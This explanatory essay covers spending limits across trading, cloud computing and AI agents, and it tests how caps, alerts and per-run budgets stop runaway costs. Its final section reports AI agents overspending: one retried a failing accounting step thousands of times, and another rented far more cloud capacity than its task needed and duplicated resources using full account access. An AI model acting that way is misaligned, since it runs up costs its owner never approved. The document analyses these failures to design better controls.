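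The auditors came close to predicting the 2022 failure. In August 2020, they reported that managers in Europe did not monitor whether traders were right to override soft blocks in PTE, the system that later accepted the $444 billion basket. They warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market. That November, a Delta One trader closed a PTE warning about a real problem and later explained that traders often received the same warning because of faulty data. The loss was minor, but the incident was good evidence that people had stopped reading the warnings.

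Supervisors gave similar warnings. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to trading firms about the importance of automatic controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades, and asked each firm to assess itself. That November it told Citigroup that its preventive controls, including checks before trading, were insufficient. In its March 2021 self-assessment, Citigroup found weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised and listed 59 things to do. In November 2021 the PRA told the bank that its controls still fell short and ordered an outside review of its high-frequency trading technology. In January 2022, three months before the basket, it criticised the self-assessment for not measuring how far the bank relied on manual rather than preventive controls.

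The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its own reviewers identified between April 2018 and May 2022, and that the bank planned to deal with the rest by the end of 2025. But none of the earlier reviews that the PRA describes singled out the missing limit on whole baskets. A bank with dozens of repairs under way can complete most of them and still lack the one that would have mattered. A percentage of effective controls has the same weakness, because it gives a minor check the same weight as the only one that could stop a $444 billion order, and a missing control may not be counted at all.

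Lists of controls can also mislead the people who review them. Citigroup had an inventory of its most important automatic limits, and the person responsible had to justify each figure every year. An outside review in 2022 found that the previous year's exercise had missed a wrongly recorded limit on open orders. PTE's checks on price and on average daily volume were not in the inventory. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to one limit on the size of price quotes without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but a yearly review is a weak check on a figure that changes several times a working day.

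After the incident, another outside reviewer examined the bank's controls. One of its main criticisms was that Citigroup tested each system separately and never followed a trade through all of them. A test of PTE alone might have confirmed that it displayed warnings and blocked orders above $2 billion, but sending an oversized basket through the whole chain in a simulated market would have shown that much of it still got through.

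The repairs took 11 days. On 5 May Citigroup cut the hard limit on a single company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million, and within a day or so it returned the limit on price movements to 5%. By 13 May it had given London a $4 billion limit on baskets and a hard block at 95% of average daily volume. The outside reviewer judged that the bank had taken positive steps to prevent a similar incident. Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain London's delay, since Citigroup finished the work so quickly and had used a basket limit in New York for nine years.

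The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024, after discounts for settling. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The fines exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss.

All these cases became public because orders reached the market, so they are a poor guide to how often limits work. If London had had New York's limit, it would have blocked the basket, the trader would have entered it again, and no regulator would have published an account of it. Firms' records of blocked orders and near misses contain some of the missing evidence. The PRA wanted Citigroup to use its own history of such events to decide which manual controls to automate first.

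## Cloud bills and the slow arrival of spending caps, 2018 to 2026

The rules that made trading firms block oversized orders don't apply to cloud computing. For years, the largest cloud companies offered most customers budget alerts but no hard limit on the total bill.

Cloud charges can grow out of control even when no program is stuck in a loop. In 2018 Vaki, a Colombian crowdfunding site, ran up about $30,000 in database charges in less than 72 hours because each page view reread the record of every contribution. The visitors were real and the site worked, so nobody had an obvious sign of the problem until the bill arrived.

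On a company's own server, a program that needs more capacity than the server has will slow down or crash, which limits the cost. Cloud companies offer automatic scaling, which adds machines as demand rises, and they charge for each one. Customers can usually set a maximum, but many keep the default.

Another common cause is a function that triggers itself. A function here is a small program that runs whenever some event occurs, and the customer pays for each run. Suppose a function makes a smaller copy of every picture that arrives in a folder, then saves the copy in the same folder. The copy counts as a new arrival, so the function runs again, and it never stops. Two functions can also trigger each other, much as the two booksellers' programs did in 2011.

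The owner may not find out for hours, because cost data arrive late. Google Cloud tells customers that actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer. Amazon updates the data behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, according to *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a guide from Convective, a firm that manages Amazon accounts. Even with three updates a day, an alert could rely on figures eight hours old.

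### Milkie Way's $72,000 test

In March 2020 Milkie Way, a start-up with seven engineers and trainees, ran into all of these problems in one test, which its founder describes in *How we accidentally burned $72,000 in two hours*. The team was building a program to collect text from web pages. Its first version used Google functions that shut down after about nine minutes, too soon to finish a website.

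To get around this, the founder sketched a new design on a board in a couple of minutes. Cloud Run, a Google service that scales automatically, would run a separate copy of the program for each web page. Each copy would read its page, then send every link it found back to the service as a new job.

The design had no rule for stopping and didn't check whether the program had already read a page. Web pages often link back to one another, so the same pages kept returning as new jobs. If each page had ten links, one job would become 1,000 after three rounds and a million after six. Google's default settings allowed up to 1,000 machines, each handling 80 requests at once. That limit ended the exponential growth but let the machines keep running at full speed.

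Most of the bill came from the database they used. The test made 116 billion reads, at 6 cents per 100,000:

116,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.06 = $69,600

At its peak the program made about a billion reads a minute, which cost $600.

The founder had set a $7 budget, but it only triggered an alert. He had also left the database on a free plan with a daily allowance, and thought the worst that could happen was using it up. The allowance would have been a hard limit if the free plan had stopped there, but Google automatically moved the database to a paid plan because the project was linked to a billing account.

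The day after the test began, he woke from a nap to emails, sent minutes apart, saying that Google had upgraded the database, the project had exceeded its budget, and his bank had declined the payment. His card had a $100 limit. That limit finally had some effect, because the failed payment led Google to suspend the company's accounts. But a card limit only restricts what a customer can pay at once, and Milkie Way still owed the rest.

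When he opened the billing page, it showed about $5,000. The total reached $15,000 five minutes later and stopped just under $72,000 after two hours. He couldn't tell whether the machines were still running or the figures were catching up. It seems more likely that the figures were catching up, since Google had already suspended the accounts and billing data lagged by about a day. The database's dashboard still showed only 42,000 reads and writes for the month.

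The founder estimates that a limit of two machines would have cut the bill by a factor of 500, to about $144. He also found that Google's monitoring tools, which track activity instead of cost, could have sent an alert within three or four minutes. At the peak rate, that delay would have cost about $2,000, so an alert alone could not have kept the cost of the test near $7.

Google took about ten days to respond to his report and eventually cancelled the charges. By then he had studied bankruptcy law and written to a dozen law firms. The suspension covered every project paid for with the same card and came three days before the company planned to launch its first product.

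### Detecting functions that trigger themselves

A check on the loop itself can run before billing data arrives. In July 2023, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, announced such a check for Lambda, its service for running functions (AWS, 2023).

AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains how Lambda detects a function caught in a loop. Each event that triggers a function carries a hidden label that counts how many times it has already triggered that function. When the function passes the event to another supported service, Amazon's software updates the label. If the event returns to the function, the count goes up again. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the owner.

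The notice can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, and Amazon sends at most one email a day about each function. The delay matters much less than a late budget alert would, because Lambda has already stopped the loop. The check is free and on by default, so it also protects people who have never heard of it.

The check works only if every service in the loop passes the label along. Amazon's DynamoDB database doesn't, so a loop that runs through it can continue indefinitely. A loop can also continue indefinitely if its function uses old versions of Amazon's software. At first the check covered only a queue service and a notification service. Amazon added file storage later, so the original check would have missed the function that copies pictures. AWS (2026) announced that the check had reached all of Amazon's commercial regions by August 2026, three years after its launch.

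Retry loops are another gap. When a function fails and the queue automatically resends the message, AWS doesn't count the new attempt towards the 16, so the owner needs to set a separate limit on retries.

The count also seems to measure the length of a chain, not its number of branches. If every run starts one more, a fault causes 16 runs. If every run starts two, it can cause 65,535, and if every run starts ten, as in the example of web pages with ten links, it can cause more than a quadrillion. A fault like Milkie Way's would hit the maximum number of machines long before the sixteenth round.

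The check can also stop useful work. A program might fetch a long list one page at a time, with each run starting the next. Lambda can't distinguish this from a fault, so it stops the program after 16 pages unless the owner has turned the check off for that function. When a queue delivers messages in batches, Lambda uses the highest count in the batch and drops the whole batch if that count exceeds 16, so harmless messages can be dropped along with a looping one.

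### Bills caused by strangers

Some owners have received large bills even though their own programs worked correctly. In *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (April 2024), the engineer Maciej Pocwierz described creating a private storage folder, which Amazon calls a bucket, for a test. Two days later he owed more than $1,300, and the bill showed nearly 100 million requests in a single day. A popular open-source program happened to use his bucket's name as the placeholder for its backup folder, so copies of the program around the world were trying to save files in his bucket.

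The bucket was private, so Amazon refused the requests, but it still charged him for them. Amazon cancelled his bill as an exception. In May 2024 it changed its pricing so that bucket owners no longer pay for unauthorised requests that it refuses from outside their account or organisation. This ended those charges for every customer without anyone having to set a spending limit.

A more expensive case followed in April 2026. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget of A$10 (about US$7) on his Google Cloud account. The account ran up a bill of A$25,672.86 (about US$18,392) overnight, as Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports. An intruder had found the web address of a service that Davies had published months earlier and sent it more than 60,000 requests. Google's software approved each request using a key stored with the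 service, so the intruder didn't need to steal it.

Each request cost about 31 US cents on average. The budget only triggered an alert, which Davies saw the next morning, after Google had charged A$10,000 to his card. Another A$15,000 went through while he was talking to Google support. He later found nine Google safety features that could have helped, all of them off by default.

Google had also set a cap on his account. It puts customers in tiers, each with a spending cap, and moves them up as they spend more. Davies started in a tier with a $2,000 cap. When his spending passed $1,000 during the attack, Google automatically moved him to a tier with a cap of between $20,000 and $100,000.

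The article's headline gives the original cap as $1,400. This is probably the same cap as the A$2,000 one, which is about US$1,430 at the article's exchange rate, though the article doesn't make the cap's currency clear. In either currency, enforcing the cap would have cut the bill by roughly 90%.

Automatic promotion helps a growing business, which would otherwise have to ask for a higher limit at its busiest time. It also protects the provider, since customers who have paid larger bills are less likely to default. But a cap that rises with spending does little to stop runaway spending. OpenAI also moves customers to higher limits automatically, according to its *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, although any hard limit the customer sets is separate.

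Davies' bill resulted from an intrusion, so it wasn't strictly a runaway. But a spending cap compares a total with a limit regardless of who sent the requests, so a theft tests it the same way a fault does. The main difference is that an intruder who gets the owner's password may be able to raise the limit, though the one in Davies' case could only send requests.

Alerts have also arrived too late in other thefts. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a Google customer reports that an €80 budget alert and a separate alert for unusual costs both arrived a few hours late. The bill showed about €28,000 when the customer decided to shut the service down, and it later rose above €54,000 as delayed charges were reported.

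Some owners didn't know their keys were worth stealing. For years Google's keys mainly identified a project, and developers often left them visible in web pages. Once somebody turned on Google's Gemini language models in the same project, anyone with an old key could also use Gemini at the project's expense. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer's account, traces the charges to a key made in 2018 for Google Maps. Criminals now trade stolen access to language models, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

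### The argument over hard limits

A hard limit can interrupt a service the customer needs, which gives cloud companies one reason to hesitate. AWS describes reaching a limit as "a disruptive experience" and recommends its limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable.

Spending limits are harder to apply to storage. Files cost money for as long as the provider keeps them, so stopping every charge would mean deleting them. Once a customer reaches the limit, the provider can keep charging for storage, keep the files at its own expense, or delete files that the customer may not be able to replace.

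A spending limit also lets strangers shut down a service, either by accident or in a deliberate attack. With a $50 limit on his whole account and Amazon's old prices, Pocwierz would have paid far less, but other people's misdirected backups would have shut down everything he ran there.

A spending limit can also act on a wrong figure. Shanklin's *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon showed some customers estimated bills of billions of dollars when they owed a few cents. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* traces the error to an update of the estimating software. The error mostly frightened customers, but an automatic limit that relied on those estimates would have shut down their services for no reason.

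Willison most wants Amazon to introduce default spending caps, because he has heard from many people who won't use its cloud for personal projects for fear that a runaway service could bankrupt them. If he is right, providers without caps are losing some business. He also expects the problem to grow as AI agents make it easier to set up services that cost money.

The two sides mostly have different customers in mind. A large shop has staff who can choose a limit or decide to have none. The default matters most to people who don't know they have a choice, such as the Milkie Way team, who had not realised that 1,000 machines was a dangerous setting for a test. The case for a default cap is therefore strong for new and small accounts but weaker for established ones, where an unrequested cap could interrupt a business that has run safely for years.

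Optional caps avoid most of the objections about outages, and they are possible. Vercel, which hosts websites, lets customers on its Pro plan set a spending limit at which all their projects pause automatically.

### The caps on offer by late 2026

In 2024 OpenAI added a monthly spending cap for individual projects and rejected requests once a project exceeded it. In *OpenAI*, Willison welcomed the cap as a way to publish a demonstration without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. But in 2025 OpenAI turned the cap into an alert. That October, the Hacker News user ea016 warned in *Tell HN* that a leaked key could cost a customer in the highest tier up to $200,000 a month.

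Customers on OpenAI's forum had relied on the old behaviour. One recalled in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* that requests used to fail soon after a project passed its limit, and had counted on this to limit the damage from faulty code. A customer who set a budget before the change and never checked it again could easily have believed that it still blocked spending. OpenAI has since restored hard limits for organisations and individual projects. The error messages listed in OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* indicate that these limits can also apply to individual keys.

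Google introduced its first spending caps on 16 March 2026, and they covered only the Gemini API, through which programs use its language models. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) notes that a billing error seven months earlier had left some developers with false bills of more than $70,000. The caps were optional, and Davies' bill came a few weeks after Google introduced them.

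In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), an early user of the spend cap reports €290 in charges for web searches the model ran, alongside about €10 of ordinary use. The cap neither stopped the search charges nor displayed them. This is a single complaint, but it shows how a cap can fail when it counts only part of a request's cost.

Google Cloud began a private trial of broader caps in April and opened them to the public in July. They became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Amazon announced spend limits on 16 September but has released them to only some customers, which is probably why Convective still wrote in December that Amazon doesn't sell a hard limit.

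| | Google Cloud | AWS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | New use of one service in one project | All resources in one project | Requests covered by the limit |
| How fast | Within minutes for AI services | AWS gives no figure | After a short delay |
| Who can use it | Direct customers, for four services | Some customers on paid plans, for up to ten projects | Customers with permission to manage the settings |
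| What can still cost money | Requests in progress, use during the delay, storage, rented machines, fixed commitments | Tax | A small amount of use during the delay |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also set a monthly spending limit for each tier of customer, according to its 2025 documentation. Customers who reached their limit had to wait for the next month or qualify for a higher tier. They could also set lower limits for separate parts of their organisation.

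Prepaid credit is a simple hard limit. OpenAI stops requests when a customer's credit runs out, so a leaked key can't cost more than the remaining balance unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups.

Google's spending caps act faster than its billing data updates. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Google does this by estimating costs from list prices, without discounts. A customer with a 30% discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore be cut off after spending about $700.

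Milkie Way's figures give a rough idea of what such a cap could save. Google's caps cover Cloud Run but not the database that produced most of the bill, though stopping Cloud Run would also have stopped the database reads. Cloud Run accounted for at most $2,400 of the $72,000, so by the time it had used up the $7 budget, the database would have cost about $200. If the cap then took five minutes to act at the peak rate of $600 a minute, the total would have been about $3,200, less than a twentieth of the real bill but more than 450 times the budget.

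The calculation assumes that both costs grew together and that a cap on Cloud Run would take effect as quickly as Nambi describes for AI services. The customer would also have had to cap the right service, since each cap covers only one service in one project.

Another weakness is that Google's caps lift automatically on the first day of the next month, and the service starts again. If nobody has fixed the fault, a program that used up a $500 cap on 20 March can spend another $500 in April. OpenAI's limits also reset every month. Google's July version kept the block until somebody lifted it. The later version is more convenient for customers who have just had a busy month, but it removes the human decision that European trading rules require before a firm restarts an algorithm.

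Amazon takes the opposite approach. A customer who reaches the limit has to raise it to restart the project. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, Amazon permanently deletes the project's data. That is a long time for an active business, but somebody who abandoned a hobby project could lose files they later wanted.

Amazon also requires the limit to be at least $20 or a cautious estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is higher. A high bill in the previous month raises that estimate. This minimum prevents shutdowns caused by ordinary variation in spending, but someone who has just had a runaway may not be able to set a low limit for the rest of that month or during the next one.

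Customers can add gentler controls that act before the limit. The first stops new machines from starting about seven days before Amazon expects a project to reach its limit. The second pauses idle machines about five days before, and the third shuts down whatever costs the most about four days before. These forecasts suit a bill that grows steadily, but they can't give days of warning about a fault that spends a month's budget in ten minutes.

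The third control can also do lasting damage. When it "pauses" some kinds of rented language-model capacity, Amazon deletes that capacity and any custom model the customer had there. The customer keeps the training data but has to train the model again.

### Refunds

Before these caps arrived, the usual remedy for a runaway bill was to ask for the money back, and for most customers it still is. Google cancelled Milkie Way's bill and waived Davies' charges, and Amazon cancelled Pocwierz's bill. All three cases were unusual and attracted attention.

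Other customers fared worse. In December 2025 a developer wrote in *Google Cloud Run cost me $4,676 in 6 weeks* that he had received one early alert, at $50, and then nothing while the bill climbed. Google reviewed the case and refused to reduce the bill. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, Wang, a British student, described a bill of £11,550 for training a language model overnight. A support worker declined to escalate her case. The customer with the 2018 key was still waiting for an answer after two months. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so we can't tell from these cases how often providers refuse.

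A refund also leaves much of the harm in place. Milkie Way lost access to its own projects just before a launch, and Davies needed several days to reach a person at Google. Mein-MMO's *He went to sleep normally* reports that Davies was still dissatisfied after getting his money back.

One argument for discretionary refunds is that customers would have less reason to test their programs or protect their keys if providers always forgave runaway bills. Some would also invent faults to avoid paying for work they had wanted. But small customers can't rely on these refunds, and one who owes $72,000 may run out of money before the provider decides.

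Deciding case by case which bills to forgive also weakens the provider's incentive to prevent overspending. A customer who overspends by $40 will often just pay. Large bills lead to complaints, but forgiving one probably costs the provider much less than its face value, because the price of computing includes a profit and some of the machines might otherwise have stood idle. Bad publicity and lost customers do give providers a reason to prevent overspending, and may have helped persuade Google and Amazon to offer caps by 2026.

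The new caps differ in who pays for usage after a customer reaches the cap but before service is cut off. Google bills the customer for it. Amazon describes its limit as the most a customer will pay for a project each month, before tax, and mentions usage that it has not charged for. If the customer restarts the project, the new limit has to be high enough to include that usage, so Amazon may charge for it then. But a customer who leaves the project paused apparently owes nothing beyond the limit, which gives Amazon a financial reason to measure spending quickly.

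## AI agents that overspend on computing, 2023 to 2026

One AI agent ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000 by repeating a step that kept failing. The agent was reportedly doing accounting work when it encountered a corrupted value, and it retried more than 15,000 times in under an hour. Pogorelec (2026) describes the case in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, citing *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

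If those details are right, the agent made at least four attempts a second, at about $3.33 each. A single request to a language model rarely costs that much, so each attempt probably involved several requests or other paid services. A limit of 20 attempts would have stopped the loop after it had spent about $67.

In May 2026 another agent cost its owner $6,531.30 in about a day by renting far more computing than it needed. The owner had asked it to index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet. Lan Tian, a member of the network, describes the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). On 9 May the agent asked the administrators to register it, saying that its instructions didn't allow it to write code in their shared files. It added that its access to Amazon's cloud would expire the following week. The members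 told it to read the guide.

The agent decided to scan the network at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case something failed. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it rented five Amazon machines, each with 48 virtual processors, that could together carry 112.5 gigabits a second. Members of the network thought a $5-a-month server, which the bill would have covered for 109 years, would have been enough.

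The agent then ran its setup script repeatedly, creating duplicates of everything it had rented. These probably cost more than the original mistake. If the five machines alone had produced the bill in 24 hours, each would have cost $54 an hour, far more than Amazon charges for machines of that size. Some members also misled the agent for fun and tried to waste its Amazon traffic, which may have added to the total.

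The owner noticed when Amazon charged their card, and Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. The owner concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen a smaller machine, but the owner had also given this one full access to the account with nothing to stop it.

A retry loop and a poor purchase need different checks. Software can detect a loop by counting repetitions, whatever the work is worth. But five large machines are a normal order for some customers, so a check on purchases has to use information about the task or a size limit that the owner set in advance. Trading firms faced the same two problems when Infinium placed thousands of one-contract orders and Citigroup placed a single enormous basket. A limit on total spending can stop both, if it counts the right costs quickly.

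### Khan's catalogue of incidents

Cases like these attract attention because of the sums involved. Khan looked for more ordinary ones in the public bug reports of agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. Khan's June 2026 catalogue lists 63 confirmed incidents in 21 projects, dating from 2023 to April 2026.

Khan started with projects that had at least 1,000 stars from users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He kept those that offered some kind of cost limit or had a fault report about overspending. He then searched their reports for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. These comprise the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that the software's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a spending control and 5 borderline cases.

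This method shows that the same failures recur in software written by different people, but not how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for having the problem. He makes no claim about frequency. Yearly entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but people were also using many more agents by then.

To check whether his choice of projects had created the pattern, Khan chose 20 popular agent projects without first looking for cost problems. He found 63 possible cases in 12 of them (the main catalogue also has 63, by coincidence), and the main causes were the same. This is useful support for the pattern, although he sorted these cases alone and had the full discussion for only about 25 of them.

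A second person sorted the entries in the main catalogue without seeing Khan's answers. Their agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, when they labelled entries as fixed faults, unfixed faults, maintainers' comments or requests for features. That is high, but the figure of 63 relies on different categories, which Khan split separately. He warns that the line between an incident and a request is the least reliable one. Somebody who asks how to control costs may be complaining about a bill or suggesting an improvement.

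Agreement was much lower, at 0.44, on why the overspending happened. Khan's eight groups of causes cover all 110 entries, not only the confirmed incidents:

| Main cause | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing text sent to the model | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No overall spending limit | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
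| Settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The ranking of causes is only approximate because some cases fit more than one category. An agent that keeps retrying while its record grows could be classified under retry loops or growing text, and two careful raters might choose differently. Raters agreed most closely on poor visibility of costs, with a kappa of 0.78. It is therefore safer to call retry loops a common cause in these reports than the most common one.

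Most of the sums are small. The worst incident cost one user about $2,150, which is much of the catalogue's total but less than a twentieth of the bill in Mandiant's case. Larger losses may be missing, because companies probably rarely describe a $50,000 mistake in a public fault report, and Khan's search excluded commercial products with private code.

Maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two of hearing about it. Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overspend before a user had paid for it, though, as with the trading failures, limits that worked would have left little public record.

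### Paying for the same text again

Because an agent rereads its whole record in every round, one that gets stuck becomes more expensive as it continues. In the earlier example of 2,000 new tokens a round, with no discount for repeated text, the input for a run of n rounds is:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1) tokens

Doubling the number of rounds from 100 to 200 therefore raises the total from about 10 million tokens to 40 million. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the first 100 rounds cost about $30 and the next 100 cost about $90. The cost per round rises from less than a cent in round 1 to $1.20 in round 200.

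With caching, the provider stores text it has recently processed and charges less to reuse it. A 90% discount on the repeated text would cut the 200-round bill from about $121 to $13, but doubling the number of rounds would still nearly quadruple the cost.

Another option is to shorten the record. If the software caps it at 100,000 tokens, token use per round stops rising after round 50, and 200 rounds use 17.6 million tokens instead of 40.2 million. However, the agent may lose something it needs. A maintainer of smolagents, one of the frameworks in the catalogue, said the project had decided against cutting earlier steps because this would cause "silent errors".

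Shortening an agent's record can also run up costs directly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the process that condenses the record got stuck in a loop. One user spent $235 in four days, and at least ten other reports described similar symptoms. In a framework called Mastra, a second model that observed the agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call, which would cost $6 at $3 per million.

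### Two agents spending the same $10

Agents that share a budget can each spend the same remaining money, even if they all check the balance first. If two agents both see $10 left and each starts a $10 job before the other records its cost, the owner pays $20.

Khan reproduced this fault with three helpers that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The cap was $0.0006 and each call cost $0.00023, so the budget covered two calls but not three. In the unguarded version, all three helpers checked the total before any had recorded a cost, and together they overspent by 15% in all 30 runs.

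Three guarded designs stayed within the cap in every run. The first used a lock, which lets only one helper at a time check the balance and reserve money. The second used the same kind of lock but was written in Rust, a different programming language. The third, also in Rust, divided the budget into separate shares before the helpers started.

The guarded designs also got less done. With the lock, the first helper reserved $0.00031, somewhat more than its call would cost. The remaining $0.00029 was too little for a second reservation, so the other two helpers gave up, although one could have gone ahead if they had waited for the first to return its unused money. Dividing the budget gave each helper $0.0002, which wasn't enough for one call, so none of them did any work. When Khan raised the cap to $0.001, all three helpers finished and stayed within it.

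The 30 runs are closer to a single test, because Khan used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. They show that the fault exists but give little evidence of how often it would occur in real use. The result also depended on the cap. The unguarded version would have stayed within any cap above $0.00069, so a programmer who tested it with a generous cap would have seen nothing wrong.

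Microsoft made a similar mistake while building TokenOps, software that controls the cost of each run. (A run is everything one or more agents do on a task, from the first model call to the last.) In a test, a research agent passed its findings to an agent that summarised them, and the two had a joint limit of $2. But each kept its own count, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4, even if they didn't work at the same time. The system passed every test despite this flaw. The developers fixed it by moving the count into a single record that both agents read and update.

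The Rust compiler can catch some of these mistakes before a program runs. In Khan's design, a program can hand over a budget only once, so the compiler rejects code that gives the same budget to two helpers. A correctly written lock gives the same protection, but a programmer has to remember to write it. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line counter in Python, a more common language, worked just as well. None of the 21 projects in his catalogue uses Rust, so most existing agents would need the lock or a rewrite in Rust.

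### Limits on steps

Many frameworks let a programmer limit how many steps an agent takes. A step limit is easy to understand and will eventually stop a loop, but it is a poor substitute for a cost limit. In the example of the growing record, a limit of 100 rounds allows a bill of $30, and a limit of 200 allows $121. An owner who doubles the limit for a difficult task may not expect the maximum bill to roughly quadruple.

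Khan gave several frameworks a task that made them retry, with a budget of $0.0054. On an Anthropic model, the frameworks that only counted steps spent as much as 1,395% of the budget. Programs that tracked dollars did better, but they checked the total only after each call, so they made one call that exceeded the budget. A program that reserved the cost of each call before making it never exceeded the budget.

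These percentages exaggerate the difference for larger budgets. One extra call can be a large share of a budget of about half a cent, but the same call would hardly matter with a budget of $50. The step limits were also not designed to control spending, but Khan included them because programmers in his catalogue had relied on them to do so.

Step limits are still worth having because they work without any cost data. A limit of 20 attempts could have stopped the accounting agent even if its owner's billing figures were a day old.

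### Reserving the cost before each call

To reserve the cost of a call, a program estimates the most the call could cost, based on the input text and the longest reply it will allow. It sets that amount aside, or refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. After the reply arrives, it records the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget.

This method never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call in 160 of Khan's runs, at settings that varied how much the models' answers changed from one run to the next. That is better evidence than the 30 nearly identical runs of the delegation test.

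A program that enforces a budget cautiously can refuse tasks that the budget would have covered. In a trial with Rig, a framework written in Rust, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a cap of $0.05, when all 40 would have cost about $0.073. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the program refused the other 18. At the average cost per task, the unspent money would have covered about five more, but the program refused them because it was setting aside nearly six times what each task cost.

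More accurate estimates waste less of the budget. A version that adjusted its estimates as it went typically set aside about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the estimate very close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay may not matter for an overnight job, but it would add three to six minutes over 200 rounds.

Reasoning models make it harder to estimate what a call will cost. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and the owner pays for this text even if the provider hides it. According to Khan, the setting that limits the length of a reply doesn't limit this reasoning. Suppose a program allows a reply of 1,000 tokens, at $15 per million, and reserves 1.5 cents for it. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a full-length reply, the owner pays 31.5 cents, 21 times the reserved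 amount. The program can detect the overrun only after the call.

Microsoft cites research in which reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as an ordinary model on a trivial question without being more accurate. Khan reports that people's first estimates of hidden reasoning have been wrong by a factor of ten. For reasoning models, he recommends relying mainly on the provider's settings for how much a model may reason, and using reservations as a second layer of protection.

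### Controlling a whole run

Much of the existing software for limiting costs checks one request at a time and adds up spending by access key. It can't always identify which requests belong to the same run, because one run may use several keys, providers and computers. TokenOps labels each run and includes the label with every model call, so all the run's costs count towards one total.

Before each call, TokenOps compares the run's total spending with its budget. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it already has. If the next call might cost more than the remaining money, TokenOps shortens the reply or stops the run. After stopping a run, it refuses further calls until a person restarts the run. European rules require a similar block on trading algorithms that have repeated themselves too often.

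TokenOps also looks for loops directly. If an agent repeats an action and keeps getting the same result, TokenOps sends it a correction, then stops the run if the repetition continues. This might have caught the accounting agent after a few attempts, if each one failed in the same way. The developers used fixed rules for these decisions because they didn't want the agent to decide whether to stop itself.

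Trying a correction first reasonably addresses the main objection to hard limits, that they interrupt useful work. Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials with two existing agent systems. The average cost per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within budget rose from 67% to 96%.

However, Microsoft compared TokenOps only with runs that had no spending control, so the test doesn't show how much better it is than a simple cap. The cheaper runs may also have produced worse answers. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't check whether an answer is right, and the company hasn't yet built a way to judge whether a run is worth its cost.

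The default settings also bring back a little of the fault the developers fixed. In its strictest mode, TokenOps looks up the shared total before every call, which takes time when the agents run on different computers. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the shared total just after each call, so two agents that start calls at nearly the same moment can still spend against the same remaining budget. The possible overspend is much smaller than a whole second budget, but it grows with the number of agents working at once.

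### What account limits can and can't catch

The monthly spending caps that cloud companies now offer are slow to catch a single bad run. Microsoft says this is because a cap acts on a total that the provider calculates after the money is spent. That was generally true until recently, but some caps now take effect within minutes.

Even with perfect, instant figures, a monthly cap would also have to be large enough for a month's work. Suppose an owner expects 1,000 runs a month at $2 each and sets a cap of $3,000. If a run goes wrong on the first day, it can spend up to 1,500 times its normal cost before the cap stops it and every other agent on the account. A limit of $20 per run would have stopped the bad run at less than a hundredth of the cost and left the other agents working.

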